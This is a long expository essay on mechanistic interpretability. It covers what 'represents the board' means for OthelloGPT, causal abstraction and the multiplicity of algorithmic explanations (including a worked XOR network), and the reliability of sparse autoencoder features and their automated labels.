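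Priestley's work illustrates the second criticism. In the 1780s he repeatedly heated calx in inflammable air, watched the gas disappear and the metal return, and concluded that he was adding phlogiston. He was actually adding hydrogen, which lacked most of the properties that chemists had given to phlogiston. Similarly, researchers can change any activation in a network, which makes the third step much weaker for networks than it was for libido or for the gene in 1909. If moving the activations along some direction reliably changes a model's answers, then the direction is real by Hacking's test, but the test does not establish that the direction has the other properties people associate with the word "belief".

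## Board state: a network trained on Othello moves

The position on a game board has a short list of properties, whereas there is no agreed list for "belief". Anyone who knows the rules can also work out the position from the moves. Researchers who look for a board inside a network can therefore check their findings against a known answer, which geneticists in 1909 could not do.

Most of this research uses the game of Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs fill the central squares at the start, so the record of a game is a list of at most 60 squares. The list doesn't give the discs' colours. Finding them requires replaying the game, because a single move can flip discs several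 squares away.

### A network trained on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, built like a small language model, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move. The data did not give the rules, or even indicate that square C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had not seen, that copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

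A network might predict legal moves without keeping track of the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to look for a representation of it. Each probe received the activations from one layer and classified a square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20% of the time. They were wrong about 27% of the time on an untrained network, so training seemed to have made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network has a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

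The researchers then tested whether the board information in the activations affects the network's predictions. In each of 1,000 cases, they picked a position and one disc, and used the rules to work out which moves would be legal if that disc had the other colour. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers also draw on activations that still reflect the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12.

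Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards can't have appeared in training, so memorized games don't explain these predictions. The internal board therefore meets the two causal conditions in the toy theory of belief: the input changes it, and changing it changes the output.

### Whether the probe or the network works out the board

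The nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game. The probe's accuracy would then show only that the network retains its input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a check for this problem. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the assigned tags. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as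 its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because this second probe could learn almost any labels, its success on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

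Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to success on random tags. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, so a layer that makes words easy to identify also makes the tags easier to memorise. Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt the labels to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning get the same random label, because position alone might predict the real labels.

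The closest Li and colleagues came to a random-label test was probing an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves. A probe that could replay games from any trace of the moves should have done well on that network, and theirs did not. But training might make the moves easier to recover, so this check couldn't rule out that the probe was replaying the games. Successful linear probes would be more convincing.

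### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found such probes by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. At the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right only about 75% of the time, and nonlinear probes for the same labels were right 98.7% of the time.

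The network predicts moves for both players, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. Suppose a quantity *a* is +1 when the disc on some square belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. As long as a black disc stays black and the players alternate, *a* alternates between +1 and −1. A linear probe for "black" must give *a* a fixed weight, so whatever the weight's sign, *a* pushes the probe towards the wrong answer on every other turn. A nonlinear probe can combine *a* with information about whose turn it is and get the colour right each time. So the doubt about the nonlinear probes was partly justified. They were translating the network's terms into the researchers', which is where the nonlinearity came from, though they probably weren't replaying the game.

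The new labels made editing the board much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found components of the network that take information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that take it only from the opponent's.

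Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". The older probes' outputs were not false, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours". The mistake was about the form of the representation. Interventions alone would not have exposed it, because edits with the older probes had worked almost as well. The clue was that linear probes had failed, which Li and colleagues had reasonably explained by calling the representation nonlinear. The new labels were better because they gave equally good predictions with simpler operations and explained components that the old labels would have left puzzling.

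We may not always be able to choose between two vocabularies by asking which is simpler. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suspect that the more natural description depends on the observer.

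Later experiments on the Othello network, which researchers call OthelloGPT, have made the referent of "board state" more definite. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a search for a second copy of the board. A linear probe was right 99.4% of the time. After the researchers removed the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels. The second toy network had two equally good candidates for the referent, but OthelloGPT doesn't seem to, unless the other one is nonlinear.

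Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the separate directions share a structure. A linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that instead learns one vector per square, one per label, and a way of combining them. It was about as accurate with 56,582 learned numbers as the linear probe was with 98,304, and the 192 directions could be calculated from it. "The board representation" could therefore mean either the directions or the structure that generates them. The choice matters little because both descriptions give the same board.

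### What "represents the board" covers

The phrase "represents the board" combines several claims. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the claim that the activations carry enough information to reconstruct the board and the claim that the network uses that information. Both are true of OthelloGPT, but people who hear the phrase are likely to take it to mean more than these two claims.

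Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the network first got the board right and at which layer it first got the legal moves right. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes came first, which one might not expect if the network derives them from the board. This became more common as the game went on. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the network has more than one way to find a legal move, and that a simpler one is often enough once few squares are empty. Late predictions are also less reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% figure counts only the top prediction.

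A network that represents the board should also treat a position the same way however the players reached it. Whether it does seems to depend on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a copy of their network on a much smaller set of championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues report a 2024 study in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

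Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for a representation of the board in seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard fitted a mapping from one model's activations to another's, rather than using probes, and measured how well they matched. They report "up to 99% accuracy", but the similarity scores they list range from 69.2% to 97.2%.

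They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker in an important respect, because the scores compare models with each other and not with the board. Models that encode lists of moves in similar ways would also match, even if none of them tracked the discs. Newman's objection to Russell applies, since finding a shared structure doesn't show what it is a structure of. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and 15% to 38% of their moves were still illegal.

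The broadest expectation is that a network with a model of the board will use it for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving every board a random label, 0 or 1. They further trained 100 copies of a network, each on 100 examples with a new set of labels, and looked at how each copy labelled other openings. If the network relies on the board, two openings that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their Othello-trained transformer (the same type of network as OthelloGPT) scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for a transformer with no Othello training. The Othello-trained network was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves.

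Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks group positions by their legal moves instead of by the state of the board. But their test used only ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another, and some of their other results suggest that the networks do represent the board. In predicting whether Black or White had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch on that task. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that in networks trained on more than one version of the game, edits based on one version's probes worked nearly as well on another.

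One possible explanation is that the network computes the board in its middle layers and has partly converted it into legal moves by the end, so further training on a few examples picks up mostly the legal moves. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the error rate of nonlinear probes rises from 1.7% to 4.6% at the last layer. But it is only a guess, and Vafa and colleagues studied a different network, with twelve layers.

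Papineau argued that disagreement about part of a definition is harmless if whatever fits the agreed part also fits the disputed part. If "represents the board" means that something inside the network tracks the discs and affects the predicted moves, the phrase refers to the "mine" and "yours" directions in OthelloGPT. If the phrase also requires a model of the game that the network applies to any new task, it isn't clear that anything in these networks qualifies.

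## Algorithm: saying which computation a network performs

A claim about a network's algorithm covers more than a claim that the network represents one thing, such as a board, because an algorithm has several intermediate results and an order for working them out. Outputs alone can't show which algorithm a network uses, since different algorithms can give the same answer. For example, someone can multiply 12 by 15 by adding up fifteen twelves or by adding 12 × 10 to 12 × 5, and both methods give 180. Researchers who say that a network "implements" one of these methods mean that it goes through that method's intermediate results on the way to its answer.

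A complete list of the network's multiplications would be accurate but far too long to understand. It is hard to determine when a shorter description is true of the full calculation.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The most common answer is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. To match a network to it, a researcher sorts the neurons into groups, one for each variable, plus a group of leftovers that the description ignores. For each group, a map turns the neurons' activations into a value of the variable. Write τ for all these maps together, and ω for the rule that pairs an intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

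τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

In other words, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that are supposed to encode some variable. Then they run it on another input, the base, replacing those activations with the recorded ones. They make the same swap for that variable in the algorithm and compare the algorithm's output with the network's.

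One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a task with four shapes, where the right answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. For the base input "triangle, triangle, triangle, square", the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is "false". If we then copy over only the first pair's result from a source input whose first pair is unequal, both pairs count as unequal and the algorithm's answer becomes "true". If the network follows this algorithm, copying the matching activations should also change its answer to "true", even though its input hasn't changed.

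Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

A variable may share neurons with other variables. The "mine" direction in OthelloGPT, for instance, runs across many neurons. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then convert back. The simplest useful alignment map is a rotation, which replaces the original axes with tilted ones. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps.

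### One network that computes XOR in two ways

XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it.

- "One without the other": work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 if either is true.
- "At least one but not both": work out "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

A small network that fits both is easy to build. In the network below, max(0, …) turns negative numbers into zero, an operation many real networks also use.

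- First hidden layer: p = max(0, A − B), q = max(0, B − A), r = max(0, A + B − 1)
- Second hidden layer: s = p + q + r, t = r
- Output: 1 if s − t is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

| A | B | p | q | r | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first hidden layer, p is "A but not B" and q is "B but not A". In the second, s is "A or B" and t is "A and B". The network therefore computes the intermediate results of both algorithms, and both sets pass the causal test. If we copy p from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), p and q are both 1, which no input produces. The network then gets s = 2 and t = 0 and outputs 1, as "one without the other" requires. If we copy s from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 0), the network has s = 1 and t = 0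 and outputs 1, which is what the other algorithm gives when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Both algorithms score 100% on all sixteen pairs of base and source for each variable.

Both short descriptions are true, but each leaves something out, so it would be a mistake to ask which one the network really uses. In a longer description that includes both, the network computes p, q and r and then combines them into s and t. Someone who refers to "the algorithm this network implements" assumes there is only one, and the accepted test doesn't support that assumption.

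### Counting explanations in trained networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR.

Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Logical steps such as "and" and "or" could be assigned to a circuit's neurons in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and search for neurons that match it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with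 perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations and more mappings. Networks with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 circuit interpretations and 8 mappings, while networks with five had medians of 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered both numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

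The explanations differ less than these totals suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every mapping they found. Of 56 candidate formulas, four passed. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. The other two are related in the same way, but add a redundant check of "A or B" at the end. The four formulas therefore amount to one algorithm, with or without the redundant check. There may also be so many circuit interpretations partly because they only had to be consistent with the neurons' activations and didn't have to pass any interchange interventions.

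Some of the disagreement is real, though. In one circuit, a neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if we set the threshold between high and low at −0.003, and "neither" if we set it at 0.321. The rest of the circuit can be interpreted to fit either choice, with a second neuron taking the opposite role. These two interpretations are harder to merge into a longer one than the two XOR algorithms, because they give the neuron different values when exactly one input is 1. It may be better to describe the neuron as having three values, but Méloux and colleagues only considered variables with two.

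It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But these final layers are about as small as the XOR networks, so the result is better evidence about the effect of realistic data than about the effect of network size.

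### Maps that fit any algorithm

In the XOR examples, the maps are simple, and the ambiguity comes from the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the network hardly matters when the maps are complicated. It proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, if the alignment map can be any reversible function and five assumptions hold.

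1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

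The proof covers interchange interventions, including repeated ones, but not arbitrary changes to the activations. It builds a lookup table into the map. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input. Since a single real number can hold unlimited information, the map can convert the activations into new numbers, each of which identifies the input by itself and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. When a researcher swaps in a number from another input, the result is usually a combination that the network never produces by itself. The map can therefore be defined to convert that combination back into activations that lead to the algorithm's output, which requires little more of the network than that it can produce each output.

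A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. When the task was to compare two pairs, linear maps fitted the usual algorithm well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third. Flexible maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, and they scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first item and then does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% whichever map was used. A flexible map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not to the full training set, so the map was probably too small for the lookup table it needed.

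They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But flexible maps fitted the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and fitted it perfectly when the weights were random. A model with random weights can't work out who received the mango, but after a swap the map determines which activations are put back, and these can be ones that produce the right name. The fifth assumption matters only when there is no swap, because the map then returns the activations unchanged.

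### Newman's objection again

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a version of Newman's objection, with "some map or other" in place of "some relation or other". Newman's objection requires that the observable predictions be true and that the world contain enough things. The theorem similarly requires that the network give the right answers and that its layers have enough room.

The theorem also shows that Papineau's remedy of using words like "causes" in the definition is weaker than it looked. The definition of causal abstraction is already causal, and the swaps do change what the network outputs. But the definition still rules out almost nothing, because the map determines which quantities the causal claims are about.

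The analogy is limited because Newman needed only the right number of things, whereas Sutter and colleagues need every layer to preserve the whole input. The XOR network above doesn't do this. In its second hidden layer, s is 1 and t is 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map, however flexible, can recover "A but not B" from that layer. Real networks may lose less of the input. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs to their small network and found no two with the same activations.

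A second difference is that Newman could define his relation with a list of pairs that never needed extending, whereas a trained map can be tested on inputs that weren't in its training data and can fail on them. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the 410-million-weight model with random weights. On the trained version of that model, flexible maps still fitted perfectly and linear ones fairly well.

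### Which maps should count

That experiment suggests that a map should count only if it works on new inputs, because a map that fails on new names reflects memorised answers rather than something the network computes. But this rule isn't strict enough. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two known algorithms for the same logical task, so they knew in advance which one was right. Flexible maps fitted the wrong algorithm almost as well as the right one, even on test inputs that hadn't appeared in training. The rule doesn't help with XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

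Linear maps did much better in that experiment. When the network had learned the first algorithm, they fitted it perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time. When it had learned the second, they fitted that one perfectly and the first about 65% of the time. This is the best evidence for restricting maps to linear ones, but the training had forced each variable into its own set of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. The experiment shows that linear maps can identify an algorithm stored in this way, but it doesn't show that networks store algorithms in this way without such training.

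There is some reason to expect that networks often represent quantities linearly. Each layer begins by multiplying the previous layer's activations by weights and adding up the results, so it can read off in one step a quantity that lies along a direction. But Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented the days of the week as a circle and numbers as a helix. They also point out that a method that assumes linear representations can't be used to find out whether representations are linear. In the trained Pythia model, the score of the linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability, which seems to support using linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they "cannot make this intuition formal". Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may contribute something that isn't in the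 model.

Restricting the maps doesn't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because their maps, like the ones for the XOR network above, depended only on whether a neuron's activation was high or low.

One might therefore prefer the simplest algorithm as well as the simplest map. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would help, and ask why an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one because it involves one more neuron. The simplest algorithm also depends on which steps count as basic. If the basic steps are "and", "or" and "not", then "at least one but not both" takes four steps and "one without the other" takes five. If "X but not Y" also counts as a single step, both take three. Some steps may be more natural than others, as Lewis would say, but it is hard to see what would make "and" more natural than "but not". The way the network's own neurons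 work doesn't favor either, since a single neuron can compute either one.

### Checking the steps as well as the output

Interchange interventions compare only final outputs. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They require a researcher to supply translations from activations to the algorithm's variables and back. The interpretation must then meet four axioms at every step.

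- If the network and the algorithm both start from the input, the translated activations match the algorithm's variables.
- If the algorithm performs just one step, starting from the network's translated activations, its result matches the network's next activations.
- If the algorithm runs from the input up to some step and the network takes over from there, the final output stays the same.
- If the algorithm replaces just one step of the network's calculation, the final output also stays the same.

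Each condition may fail on a small proportion of inputs, which researchers can estimate from a test set. Errors can add up across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier study of a network that does modular addition, and to a network they trained themselves. Their own network takes a logical formula with five variables and ten clauses, each of the form "x or y", and determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. They concluded that its first layer sorts the formula into clauses and its second tries different assignments. There are only 32 possible assignments, so even a small network could do this. They report that the interpretation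 satisfies the axioms.

The axioms rule out interpretations that get the right output through the wrong intermediate steps, which is an improvement. But they don't guarantee that only one interpretation will pass, and Palumbo and colleagues say that they may not be sufficient. Both algorithms for the XOR network satisfy all four axioms without error. For "one without the other", the translation back into activations sets r to 0, which never changes the output. For "at least one but not both", the translation computes "A or B" from the first hidden layer as p + q + r. The researcher chooses the translations for each interpretation, so applying the axioms still requires deciding which translations to allow.

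### Whether there has to be one answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that has learned to generalise contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that this is the right one to find. They call a person's explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's activations layer by layer, so two explanations with the same outputs can differ in faithfulness.

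This rules out a description whose steps occur nowhere in the network, but it doesn't obviously help choose between two descriptions when the steps of both occur. Comparing "A or B" with a list of activations also requires a way to translate between them. Without one, only the complete list of what the network does matches perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The paper's standard is otherwise permissive, and it counts an abstraction of a circuit as faithful if the abstraction's output is close enough to the circuit's.

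Méloux and colleagues are open to accepting several explanations. Physicists can describe the same moving bodies with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make the same predictions, and few of them worry about which is true. If people want an explanation in order to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. This seems right for the XOR network, but less so when two explanations agree on every tested input and disagree about the rest. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will behave in a new situation the way it does in tests can't treat those two as equally good.

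Work from 2026 hasn't settled on a restriction on which maps to allow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still uses causal abstraction as the standard for whether a high-level description is correct. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes a way to measure how well an explanation holds up under interventions, and treats the maps between network and explanation as part of what is being tested. As with Newman's relations, it helps to specify which map one means. "The network computes XOR by way of 'A or B' and 'A and B'" then also implies where those two results are in the network and how to read them. Such a claim is definitely true or false, and experiments can show which. The phrase "the network's algorithm" is more doubtful, because it refers to one thing only if the allowed maps permit only one algorithm.

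## Feature: the units found by sparse autoencoders

The definition of causal abstraction starts from an algorithm the researcher already has in mind. A researcher without one needs another way to divide a network into parts, which researchers usually call "features". People used the words "belief" and "algorithm" long before applying them to networks, but this sense of "feature" originated in the field, so no older usage can settle what it means.

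### Five things called a feature

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The part of the model may be a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It may also be a node in a circuit, since one influential research programme described networks as features connected by algorithms (*Understanding AI from the Inside*).

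The same sentence can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, tracks the first letters of words. Their results can be used to evaluate the sentence "The 'starts with S' feature is present when the model reads 'short'".

| Sense of "feature" | What the sentence then means | True? |
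|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | "Short" begins with S | Yes |
| Direction | A linear probe for words that start with S says yes | Yes |
| Dictionary item | The item that seems to stand for "starts with S" is active | No |
| Neuron | A single neuron detects words that start with S, and it is active | Probably not, as few neurons are that specific |
| Circuit node | A circuit for spelling "short" includes "starts with S" | Depends on what the nodes are |

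Some researchers try to keep the senses of "feature" separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary item a "latent" to distinguish it from a feature of the data, but its glossary defines one kind of latent as "features in a larger SAE". *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any subspace, such as a line or a plane in the space of activations, and leaves experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything.

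### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first hoped to use single neurons as the units, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three properties with directions 120 degrees apart if the properties rarely occur together.

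A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It takes the activations x from one place in the model and rewrites them using a dictionary of m items, where m is usually much larger than the number of activations. The first step is to calculate how active each item is:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activity of item i. The expression eᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations, like a simple probe's, and eᵢ is the list of learned weights. The learned constant cᵢ shifts the total up or down, and σ turns negative totals into zero. The second step adds up the items' directions, each in proportion to its activity:

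x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the learned direction of item i, b is a learned starting point, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. S(f) measures how much of the dictionary is in use and is often the sum of all the fᵢ. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Many recent autoencoders, known as TopK autoencoders, drop the second term and instead keep only the k most active items, setting the rest to zero. A typical k is 32 or 64.

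This objective measures only how well a few items at a time can reproduce the activations. It doesn't measure meaning or what the model does with the activations afterwards. An item that merely summarises activations is what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable. The claim that the item is one of the model's own units adds surplus meaning and needs evidence.

### Labels from the most active texts

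A dictionary can have tens of thousands of items, so researchers usually have a language model label them. They show the model texts that activate an item, especially those that activate it most strongly, and ask what the texts have in common. To score the label, they give a language model the label and a new mixture of texts and ask which ones activate the item.

Suppose a feature is most active on e-mails in which fraudsters ask for bank details, and it gets the label "deception". The label will correctly predict that the feature is active on more e-mails of this kind, but so would "requests for money" or "urgent tone", because similar e-mails share all three properties. *Case Study*, an analysis of sparse autoencoder features on the Mechanistic Validity website, calls this kind of check circular, since the label came from the same evidence that supports it.

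The scores can rule out a label that has nothing to do with the item. Joshi and colleagues say that a good score shows that the label separates texts that activate the item from texts that don't. But to choose between "deception" and "urgent tone", a researcher needs texts that have one property without the other, such as an honest but urgent request for money or an unhurried lie in a novel. According to *Case Study*, researchers rarely run such tests.

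Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a good label score requires the model to have learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, the family that Sutter and colleagues also used, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on three versions of these models that couldn't do anything useful. The first had every weight replaced with a random number. The second kept the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start and end of the model's calculation, but had random numbers everywhere else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model new random numbers for each word every time it appeared.

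They then scored the labels of 100 items from each dictionary. The control scored about as well as chance. But in many settings, labels from random networks scored nearly as well as those from trained networks, particularly in the larger models.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find an item for that word. The labelling model labelled one item from a network with entirely random weights "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The texts that activated it most mentioned Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The item responds to "Stark", and the idea of authority came from the labelling model.

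Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random networks. In trained models, dictionary items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader items still had labels that scored well. In random networks, items stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer. The average label score can hide this difference.

### Training the same dictionary twice

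If the items are the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Because the items come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to match each item in one dictionary with a partner in the other so that the matches were as similar as possible overall. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the dᵢ or the eᵢ, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

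For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the dictionaries shared only 42% of about 33,000 items. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unshared items were meaningful. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So if an auditor finds no item for deception in one dictionary, another training run might still have produced one.

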